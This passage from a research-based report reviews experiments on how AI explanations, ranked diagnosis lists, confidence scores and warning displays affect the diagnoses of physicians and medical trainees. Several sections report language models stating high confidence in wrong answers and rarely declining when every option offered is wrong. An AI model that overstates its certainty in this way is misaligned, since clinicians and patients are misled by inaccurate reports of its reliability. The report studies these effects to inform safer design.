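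When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever the form of explanation. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience and describe expertise as a "cognitive firewall", but the physicians' low accuracy to begin with may explain much of the result. Physicians who identify about one photograph in nine have very little accuracy to lose, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not change their score. The rate of commission errors, here how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis, would be a better test of resilience.

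On the same task, a larger share of students than physicians appeared to defer to the AI. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only where the AI was right. After adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants who knew less about skin disease were 7.3 percentage points more likely to be deferential than those who knew more.

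This measure can count lack of knowledge as deference. Suppose a physician ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time. Given two cases where the AI was wrong, that physician would miss both 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and so would usually count as deferential. A student who knew less would count as deferential even more often. The measure works better for the lay participants, who were right about 70% of the time without AI. A lay person who ignored the AI would miss both cases only about 9% of the time.

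The same problem affects the finding that deferential people performed worse before they saw any AI output. Among lay people, the deferential group's initial accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that the users who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but people who know more are also more likely to get a case right when the AI is wrong, and one such answer excludes them from the deferential group.

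The study does not clearly show which form of explanation is safest for students. Xu and colleagues chart their results by form and write that text explanations misled students more easily than physicians. Khanna's comparison of recommendations with and without explanations is still the clearest measurement of what an explanation adds for students.

Text did seem to have one advantage for physicians, which was a stronger correlation between their confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation. This could be useful because a physician who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can refer the patient. However, a correlation shows only whether more confident physicians were right more often, and it can be high even if all of them are overconfident.

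### Explanations in specialists' terms

Before this study, Jabbour and colleagues had reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that heat maps did not help 457 clinicians recognise a biased AI model.

Later systems for diagnosing melanoma tried to supply the reasoning that heat maps leave out by marking specific features and explaining them the way a dermatologist would. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) compared such a system with a conventional one. Clinicians trusted the explainable system more and felt more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, which is also what would happen if the explanations were merely persuasive.

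The follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), was more encouraging. The 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, by 2.8 percentage points. The gain did not vary with their experience.

This result is evidence against the idea that explanations are useless or harmful to everyone. It is weak evidence about trainees, because even the least experienced dermatologist in the study had specialist training. If a system marks an "irregular pigment network", a dermatologist can look at the marked area and disagree. A student who has never learned to recognise a pigment network will probably learn what one looks like from the system, even when the system is wrong.

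### Showing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when the explanation appeared. In half of the conditions, participants made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answer. In the other half, participants saw the AI's output from the start, then were asked to reconsider after it was hidden. Everyone therefore made two decisions about each image.

The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The two versions differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant. Those who saw the output first had about the same average accuracy when they looked at the photograph again with the output hidden.

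The difference in deference was larger. When the AI's answer came first, the share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, and the share among physicians who read text explanations was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that text shown first produced "particularly strong deference" even among these physicians.

That 19-point difference fell to 12.1 points after adjustment for the physicians' characteristics, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 28.6. The difference among lay participants was not significant after adjustment either. The measure of deference also has the weakness described above. The paper calls the result "clear evidence" for letting clinicians decide first, but "suggestive" would be fairer.

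Some evidence, however, supports showing the AI's answer early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with 101 radiologists, cites research on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved physicians' accuracy and late ones did little. A suggestion that arrives after the physician has settled on a diagnosis may come too late to correct it. Showing the AI's answer later could therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

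### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer's experiment compared three kinds of text from GPT-4. Practising US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. Of the other three groups, one saw GPT-4's standard answer (one diagnosis with little or no reasoning), one saw its list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, and one saw its step-by-step reasoning.

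The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 points above the control group's, 9.7 above the list group's and 7.2 above the standard group's. The list group's 2.5-point lead over the control group was not statistically significant.

The formats differed most when GPT-4 was wrong. When both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 80.0% of cases with the list, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard answer. For the list, "the same diagnosis" means the first one listed.

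One of the cases suggests how a list can mislead. A 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had pain and a mass in that eye, masses in her liver and damage to her spine. She had melanoma that had spread from the eye. The step-by-step answer identified it correctly, but the list omitted it and put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory disease of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis.

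Spitzer and colleagues think a list narrows the range of diagnoses a physician considers. They cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's work on fault trees, branching diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People tend to judge such a diagram complete even when important branches are missing, and a longer list can strengthen that impression. A radiologist who sees five diagnoses on the screen chooses among those five instead of asking more broadly what the patient has.

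The comments beside the diagnoses may add to the effect. In the eye case, they give reasons why lymphoma, sarcoma and the other alternatives fit less well than carcinoma. The reasons are sensible, and a reader who agrees with them may feel that someone has already ruled out the alternatives. But rejecting four poor candidates does not show that carcinoma is right. Trainees are especially prone to this mistake because medical schools teach them to list possible diagnoses and eliminate them, and the AI's list looks like a finished version of that exercise.

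The case for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the headline result suggests. Spitzer and colleagues argue that it helps physicians judge whether the AI is right. But radiologists followed wrong answers with wrong explanations just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer, so the advantage must have come largely from somewhere else.

GPT-4's own accuracy is one likely source of the 7.2-point difference between the step-by-step and standard groups. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4's answers as well as its explanations. It was right in 80% of cases with that format, 75% with the standard one and 65% with the first diagnosis on the list, so radiologists in the step-by-step group received correct advice more often. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so receiving it in an extra 5% of cases could explain up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

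Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. That comparison excludes cases in which only some of the formats were right, where the choice of format could matter most.

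The 80% figure for lists should also be treated with some caution. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, while the step-by-step answer was wrong in four, so the percentages describe different sets of cases. Some wrong answers are also easier to accept than others. In the eye case, for example, "metastatic carcinoma" is close to the truth because the woman did have a cancer that had spread. Even so, the gap between 80% and 30% is large, and designers should have a good reason to show trainees a ranked list.

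The radiologists followed a correct diagnosis about as often when the step-by-step reasoning behind it was wrong (94.0% of cases) as when it was right (90.8%). The patient is safe in either case, but a student who accepts the faulty reasoning has learned something false.

### One recommendation or several options

A list of several reasonable options might work better if it left the choice to clinicians, because having to decide could keep them thinking for themselves. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this idea with 228 US critical care physicians.

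Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Physicians treat the low pressure with fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both. The AI searched hospital records for the 100 situations most like the current patient's and ranked the treatments by how often those patients had died after each one. The researchers chose difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Five sepsis specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and only the top-rated ones counted as optimal.

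| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI advice** | 47.1% | – |
| **One recommended treatment** | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| **Two or three options to consider** | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| **One to three options to avoid** | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best, which the researchers had not expected. It did significantly better than the options to avoid, but its leads over the options to consider and over no advice could be due to chance.

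Physicians chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they worked without AI. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice, which is overreliance. But many physicians instead picked a treatment one step away from the recommendation, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these adjusted choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further from the recommendation.

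When the AI suggested several options, physicians tended to pick one of them whether the options were good or bad. Some complained that it gave contradictory suggestions with similar confidence. When the AI instead listed options to avoid and wrongly included a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation leaves physicians more attention for the patient, which fits a few participants' comments that the advice made them reassess the case. But this reassessment depends on experience that trainees lack. To adjust a poor recommendation, a doctor must know which part is wrong and what would be better, and a junior doctor who has managed three patients with sepsis may know neither. The displays differed in the number and direction of the suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how a written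 argument for one treatment would have changed the result.

### Withholding explanations from trainees

The simplest way to keep misleading explanations away from beginners is to show only the AI's prediction, which would prevent some of the harm. In Xu's study, lay people lost 21.1 points when a wrong prediction came with explanatory text and 14.6 points when it came without it. Removing the text would therefore avoid about 31% of the loss (6.5 / 21.1). The other 69% occurred with the prediction alone, and Khanna's students also abandoned many correct answers after a wrong recommendation that gave no reasons.

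Removing the text also takes away a benefit: when the AI was right, lay participants gained 4.8 points more from predictions with text than from predictions alone. Adding text therefore raises their average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). The AI in this study was right 83% of the time, so judged by average accuracy alone, lay participants did better with text, by about 3 points.

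Trainees, unlike other users, are supposed to get better, and average accuracy doesn't measure whether they do. Suppose a tool labels a rash "pityriasis rosea" without explanation. A student learns the name, but not that the rash often begins with one larger patch before smaller ones spread over the trunk. An explanation that mentions the patch tells the student what to look for in this patient and later ones. The student can also relay the explanation, not just the diagnosis, to a supervisor, who can discuss it and correct any mistakes.

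A student can learn a false explanation just as easily, and the radiologists followed correct answers even when the reasons given were wrong, which suggests that false explanations could go unnoticed. None of these experiments tested participants weeks later without AI, so there are no figures for the educational value of good explanations or the harm from bad ones to use in the break-even formula.

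Withholding explanations would also be difficult to enforce. The text in Xu's study came from a general-purpose model that was given a photograph and a diagnosis and asked to justify the diagnosis. A student with access to a chatbot can make the same request. The hospital would then have no control over the wording and no record of what the student read.

The form of the explanation can instead depend on what the trainee is doing. For an urgent decision without a supervisor nearby, the evidence gives some support for showing a single suggestion and very little for showing a ranked list. When the trainee is studying, a full explanation is more useful and the risk to patients is lower. Sivaraman and colleagues propose showing the most direct information first and letting users open the details if they want them. Xu and colleagues propose giving clinicians a short rationale in routine cases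 and adding similar images or conflicting features when the clinician's diagnosis differs from the AI's.

A teaching hospital could also delay the explanation until a biopsy, another test or a senior doctor has settled the diagnosis. Trainees would then know whether the AI's answer was right when they read its reasons, and could learn from those reasons without relying on them to diagnose the patient. In the case of the benign mole, the student would see the comment about asymmetry next to a biopsy result that ruled out melanoma, and could work out why a true observation had supported a wrong diagnosis. The delayed explanation would not help with the original decision, and this approach would not suit cases where nobody ever confirms the diagnosis.

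## Showing how uncertain the AI is

The explanations that Xu and colleagues tested led people towards both right and wrong answers. An uncertainty display is meant to show trainees how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that they know which ones to check most carefully. Every prediction in Xu's study came with a confidence figure, which did not prevent the losses, though they might have been larger without it.

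An uncertainty display works only if the system estimates its own reliability, the estimate matches how often the system is right, the display conveys the estimate, and the trainee acts on it.

### Where the estimate comes from

An image classifier, such as one that sorts moles into "melanoma" and "harmless", calculates a probability for each category, and the software can display it. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* notes that language models provide no such figure. They calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is, not how likely a diagnosis is to be right. In the chest-pain case, a model might put 50% on "heart attack" and 45% on "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. The top figure would look low even though the model strongly favours one diagnosis. Once the model has written a paragraph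 arguing for a heart attack, the words "heart attack" become almost certain to follow, whatever the patient has.

Researchers can avoid the wording problem by giving the model a fixed list of options. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* had models divide likelihood among the brain regions where a patient's seizures might begin. The confidence score is 0 if the likelihood is spread evenly and 1 if it all falls on one region. Average confidence rose by 21% when the prompt included worked examples of an epilepsy specialist's reasoning. If the prompt can change confidence that much, the way a trainee phrases a question may change it too.

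The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question, then sent its answer back and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot. But the model generates the score as text, just as it generates the explanation, and the score may not match how likely the answer is to be right.

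Repeated sampling puts the same question to the model several times and counts the answers. If seven out of ten are "heart attack" and three are "pericarditis", the estimate for "heart attack" is 70%. For image tools, a similar method called Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network on each pass and measures how much the results vary. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 30 such passes per model to find where the AI's outline of an infection on a spinal scan was unstable. Repeated sampling is less useful for detecting mistakes that the model makes consistently. A model that ignores the fact that the patient is leaning forward may answer "heart attack" ten times out of ten.

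A system can also compare answers from several models, or have them rate one model's answer. Another model may catch a mistake that only the first one makes. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may all repeat the same misconception, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

Another approach measures how unlike the training data a case is. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a second component to rebuild each case from the compressed version that the predictor uses. Cases like those in training are easy to rebuild, and unfamiliar ones are not. The uncertainty score is

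U = Σ wⱼ × |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|,

where xⱼ is a feature of the case, such as the patient's age, x̂ⱼ is its rebuilt value, and wⱼ is the feature's weight in the prediction. A poorly rebuilt feature raises the score only if the prediction depends on it.

Researchers often judge these methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Wang's method scored between 0.79 and 0.93 on four medical datasets. For language models, *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* cites earlier work in which repeated sampling scored between 0.68 and 0.79 on open-ended clinical questions. If a method scored 0.75 and we paired right answers with wrong ones at random, the right answer would have the higher uncertainty score in about a quarter of the pairs.

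### Checking the estimate

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. The following invented example has 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

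| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points | 3 points |
| **80%** | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points | 2 points |
| **60%** | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. That is good for a current language model, yet six of the 20 wrong answers have a stated confidence of 95%. If the system flags every answer with a confidence below 90%, it catches the other 14 wrong answers but also flags 26 right ones. If it flags only the lowest-confidence group, it catches eight wrong answers and flags 12 right ones.

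A model can have a low ECE without showing which answers to recheck. For example, if it stated 80% confidence for every answer and 80% of them were correct, its ECE would be zero. Pooling results across specialties can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence in one specialty can cancel out underconfidence in another.

### How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy in medicine

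Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from undergraduate medicine, 100 in each of 20 specialties. Accuracy ranged from 84.6% to 91.1%. Expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the fifth-best calibration.

Gemini's result shows that a model's stated confidence can give a user little information. Its accuracy was 90.4% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.094, and the paper describes it as overconfident. If all of the calibration error came from overconfidence, Gemini's stated confidence averaged about 99.8%. A trainee cannot pick out the doubtful answers if nearly every answer comes with a confidence close to 100%.

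Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for dermatology and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of the difference may be noise, since 100 questions leave only a few answers in some confidence groups. The paper suggests that dermatology may be better represented in training data, but it did not control for how hard the questions were.

Boie and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong answer in ten. A model that states 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, but none of its errors are made with high confidence. The ECE is the same for a model that states 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time, though all of that model's errors are made with high confidence.

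Some older models did much worse. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy was at most 0.124, so confidence accounted for less than 2% of the variation in accuracy. The models stated high confidence in 88.4% of the answers with the worst accuracy score. In one test in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, models reading breast tissue images were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, but their average confidence was 67.6 out of 100. Average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by less than a point.

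Newer systems are more accurate, but confident errors remain common. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 out of 2,000, compared with 988.7 for a panel of radiologists.

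The study found that several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at each confidence level, this means the models were answering cases they were more likely to get wrong than right. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine did this most. Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying cases to hand over to a radiologist, but Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, so choosing a tool by accuracy alone could mean missing the one with the most useful warnings.

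Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions in which every diagnosis offered was wrong. They had replaced the correct option with a way of declining to answer. On difficult real cases with three wrong diagnoses, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. With other wordings in its place, the model chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would pick each one 25% of the time.

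A student can easily recreate this situation by asking a chatbot, "Is this a heart attack, a clot in the lung or a torn aorta?" when the patient has pericarditis. The chatbot can reject all three, but Guo's results suggest it often will not.

Larger models found the right answer more often when it was among the options, but they did not improve as much at declining when it was missing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first raised the average rate of declining by only 2.4 percentage points on the real cases. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and exam questions may encourage a model to choose the least bad option, so the exact rates may not apply to current chatbots. The RadLE results come from newer models and suggest the same problem.

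Few developers or researchers check an AI's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field, found that only a minority of studies reported it.

### How to display the estimate

A precise figure such as "80%" usually refers to the diagnosis, not the soundness of the reasons, and Spitzer's experiment showed that a right diagnosis can come with wrong reasons. Scoring each sentence separately would not solve this, because the explanation in the chest-pain case goes wrong by leaving out findings, and a score can only flag sentences that are there.

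Phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" fit easily into an explanation, though readers may take them to mean different probabilities. Boie and colleagues cite evidence that these phrases reduce overreliance on language models, but chatbots rarely include them by default. In the commentary *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) describe a second-year emergency medicine resident whose patient has had fevers, moving joint pains and a rash for weeks. The resident has never seen a similar case. Unease normally prompts a doctor to slow down or ask a colleague, and they warn that a confidently worded answer can remove the unease without settling the diagnosis. They did not measure this effect, but it is consistent with the rise in confidence among Teng's students after they read wrong explanations.

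Colours are quick to read, but what they show depends heavily on the thresholds. Suppose a display uses red below 90% confidence, green at 100% and orange in between. Answers at 91% and 99% then look the same, even though answers at 89% and 91% get different colours. If most answers have a stated confidence of 99%, most will be orange.

For images, the display can mark where the AI is uncertain. Duan and colleagues overlaid their uncertainty estimates on the spinal scans as a coloured map, which directs the reader to a particular part of the outline. Unlike an ordinary heat map, which shows the evidence for the AI's answer, this map shows where the AI may be wrong.

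The system can also withhold an answer when uncertainty is too high. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. Some worked alone, some saw every AI prediction, and some used a version that withheld potentially harmful predictions. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a problem.

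That result came from an unusually accurate filter. By design, about 89% of the predictions it withheld were wrong. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would probably withhold many more correct ones. A stricter threshold stops more errors but also withholds more correct predictions.

Withholding answers affects trainees differently from experienced doctors, because the AI will tend to withhold them in unusual or difficult cases, where a trainee working alone is also weakest. A blank screen prevents a misleading explanation but gives the trainee no help with the patient. The trainee may also take it as reassurance, as could have happened with the missing marks on the dental X-rays. It would be clearer to tell the trainee that the system has no reliable answer and that they should call a senior colleague.

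### Confident errors

All of these displays fail when the AI is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. The trainee then sees no warning, and one who has learned to expect warnings may trust the wrong answer more than if the system had never shown any.

In a hypothetical example with invented acceptance rates, an AI gives 100 explanations, 20 of them wrong. Without uncertainty flags, trainees accept 60% of the wrong explanations, or 12. With flags, they accept only 20% of the flagged errors but 75% of the unflagged ones, because they take the absence of a flag as approval.

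| Wrong explanations accepted | No flags | Flag catches 12 of 20 | Flag catches 4 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a flag** | – | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| **Without a flag** | 12 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8.4 | 12.8 |

The better flag prevents 3.6 of the 12 accepted errors. The weaker one makes matters slightly worse than having no flags. If s is the share of wrong explanations that the flag catches, the number accepted is

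20 × [0.20 × s + 0.75 × (1 − s)] = 15 − 11s.

This equals 12 when s = 3/11, so the flag helps only if it catches more than about 27% of the errors. In the ECE example, flagging only the lowest-confidence group caught eight of the 20 errors, or 40%. At that rate, 10.6 errors would still be accepted.

The harm depends on the rise from 60% to 75%. If trainees treated unflagged explanations as they had treated all explanations before, even a weak flag would reduce the number of errors they accepted. A hospital can try to prevent that rise by stating how often unflagged explanations are wrong. If the better flag also marks 16 of the 80 right explanations, 72 explanations carry no flag and eight of them are wrong, so trainees would need to know that about one in nine unflagged explanations is wrong.

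False alarms matter too. Of the 28 explanations the better flag would mark, 16 would be correct. If the weaker flag also marked 16 correct explanations, it would mark a fifth of the correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones, which is no better than flagging at random.

False alarms also become a larger share of the flags as the AI improves. Suppose only five explanations in 100 are wrong, and the flag still catches 60% of the wrong ones and marks 20% of the right ones. It would then mark three wrong explanations and 19 right ones. A trainee who keeps finding nothing wrong with flagged explanations could reasonably stop checking them, and would then miss the three errors as well.

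### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The group had studied the harm from deliberately inserted errors in an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

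The new trial randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Each physician assessed six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the six recommendations contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light.

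Under the trial plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the system would average their ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

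Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues describe the intervention as a scalable way to preserve clinical judgment.

The abstract gives this difference for all six cases together, not separately for right and wrong advice. If every case counted equally, the gain could have come from a 15.2-point improvement on the three wrong recommendations and no change on the others. It could also combine a 20-point improvement on wrong advice with a 4.8-point loss on right advice, or come entirely from better use of right advice. These possibilities have different implications for safety. The trial does show that the warnings helped overall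 when half the advice was wrong.

The trial also didn't test the two cues separately, so either the benchmark figure or the traffic light may have produced most of the gain. The traffic light seems more likely, because a benchmark figure is the same for every case and a physician can't use it to decide which recommendation to doubt. The figure would also have been misleading in this trial if it was close to the scores that Boie and colleagues measured, because half the recommendations contained seeded errors. Khanna's students already trusted the AI only slightly more than its accuracy justified, so an accuracy figure would have had little to correct.

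Seeded errors may also have made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The three models rated a finished recommendation into which someone had inserted a mistake, and they may detect such a mistake more easily than one of their own. With natural errors, the models might agree on the wrong answer, and the light would then be green or orange.

The participants were doctors, not students, and had to have at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT or a similar model, including practice in evaluating its output. Doctors with provisional registration were eligible, so the trial may have included some who were early in their careers. A red light doesn't show which part of the recommendation to question, so a student might know to be careful but not know what to check.

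### Trust and agreement

In a small example from the study by Wang and colleagues, experts followed some wrong predictions despite seeing an uncertainty score. Five medical experts each looked at nine images of blood cells with the model's prediction and its uncertainty score. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to those six.

Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But the study had no group without scores, so the scores may have kept the experts from agreeing with even more wrong predictions. Half of the wrong predictions also had low uncertainty scores. An expert who trusted the score would have agreed with those, so some of the 12 may be failures of the score rather than the expert.

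The spinal study measured trust instead. Three residents, three attending physicians and three associate chief physicians reviewed 30 AI-drawn outlines of infected areas, half of them with an uncertainty map. With the map, average trust in the AI rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a 5-point scale. Residents' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7, while the most senior doctors' rose from 3.5 to 3.9.

A good warning should raise trust in accurate outlines and lower it in bad ones. Duan and colleagues treat the higher trust as a benefit, but they report average trust across all 30 outlines, a third of which came from the lowest quality group, so residents may have become more trusting of bad outlines too. Physicians also spent 6.6 seconds less on each case when they had the map, about 15% of their review time. They may have checked more efficiently or just checked less. The study did not measure whether they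 made better decisions, and three residents are too few to show how residents in general would respond.

The uncertainty map was reasonably informative. Its expected calibration error was 0.092, and at the chosen threshold it identified 84% of unreliable outlines. It also flagged the faulty area in four of the five cases where the AI had obviously failed. However, about one in ten outlines below the uncertainty threshold was unreliable. Duan and colleagues propose that these low-uncertainty outlines could go straight to automated measurement for surgical planning. This would remove the human check on the errors that the map misses.

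Wang and colleagues tried to make warnings more useful by showing the source of the uncertainty. In one of their examples, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with high uncertainty. The method traced most of the uncertainty to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that this entry was not enough and that the doctor needed to know how much the man smoked. A trainee who saw this display would have a specific question to ask the patient, which a score or a red light would not provide.

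In the blood-cell study, the experts saw such an explanation after judging each prediction. Their confidence generally rose when the prediction was right and fell when it was wrong and had a high uncertainty score. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores. In four of the 15 responses to these predictions, experts became more confident in the wrong prediction because the explanation matched doubts they already had.

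## Asking for the trainee's own judgment first

An uncertainty display gives no warning when the AI is confidently wrong. Trainees may still catch such an error if they have their own diagnosis to compare with the AI's. To form one, they read the case and write down a diagnosis and the findings behind it before seeing the AI's answer and explanation. They can then keep their diagnosis or change it, as the second-year students did in the pilot exercise mentioned earlier.

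Having trainees record their own answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a step in the interface that makes users think before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea is older than AI advice, and O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a forcing tool for doctors in a randomised trial, using vignettes designed to provoke biased reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice and found it could reduce overreliance.

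On average, it helped participants with a high "need for cognition" more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes this as a stable personality trait, a willingness to do demanding mental work that nobody requires. A trainee with little of this trait can meet the interface's requirement by typing the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

### Why a recorded judgment might expose an error

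In the chest-pain case, suppose the student writes down pericarditis because the pain eases when the patient leans forward and the ST elevation is almost everywhere. The chatbot then answers "heart attack" and cites the ST elevation. The disagreement gives the student a reason to look again. Comparing the chatbot's explanation with their own note makes it easy to see that the chatbot didn't mention leaning forward, which is hard to notice from the explanation alone.

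When a student mistakenly writes "heart attack, because of the ST elevation", the chatbot agrees, and the student now has what looks like a second opinion supporting the mistake.

Other students, like most of Teng's, have no sound judgment to record, and recording a guess does little to protect them from a fluent but misleading explanation. A student can also become attached to a wrong answer. If a student has just recorded a heart attack as the diagnosis and the chatbot correctly diagnoses pericarditis, the student may look for reasons to dismiss it.

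Trainees can easily give up even a correct first answer, as students in Khanna's experiment did. They all chose a drug before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done even worse seeing it first.

### Conflicting results

Three studies published in 2026 tested cognitive forcing directly, and their results conflict. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no benefit among medical students and doctors (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). Yan found a large benefit among trainee teachers (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, 2026). Vejandla and colleagues studied decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, and this report relies on the summary of their results in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong,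 Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026).

| | Heart sounds (Schlicker and colleagues) | Classroom decisions (Yan) | Psychiatric violence risk (Vejandla and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 48 final-year medical students and doctors | 218 trainee teachers | 373 people |
| **AI advice** | "Normal" or "abnormal" | A teaching plan and its rationale | Recommendations about risk |
| **Accuracy under wrong advice, AI first** | 64.6% | 37.3% | – |
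| **Accuracy under wrong advice, own judgment first** | 52.1% | 53.5% | – |
| **Result** | No benefit | Less harm from wrong advice | Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI |

The heart-sound experiment is the closest to this report's subject. Its participants are called physicians, but 18 of the 48 were final-year students and 19 were residents. Each person classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The others listened, gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could revise.

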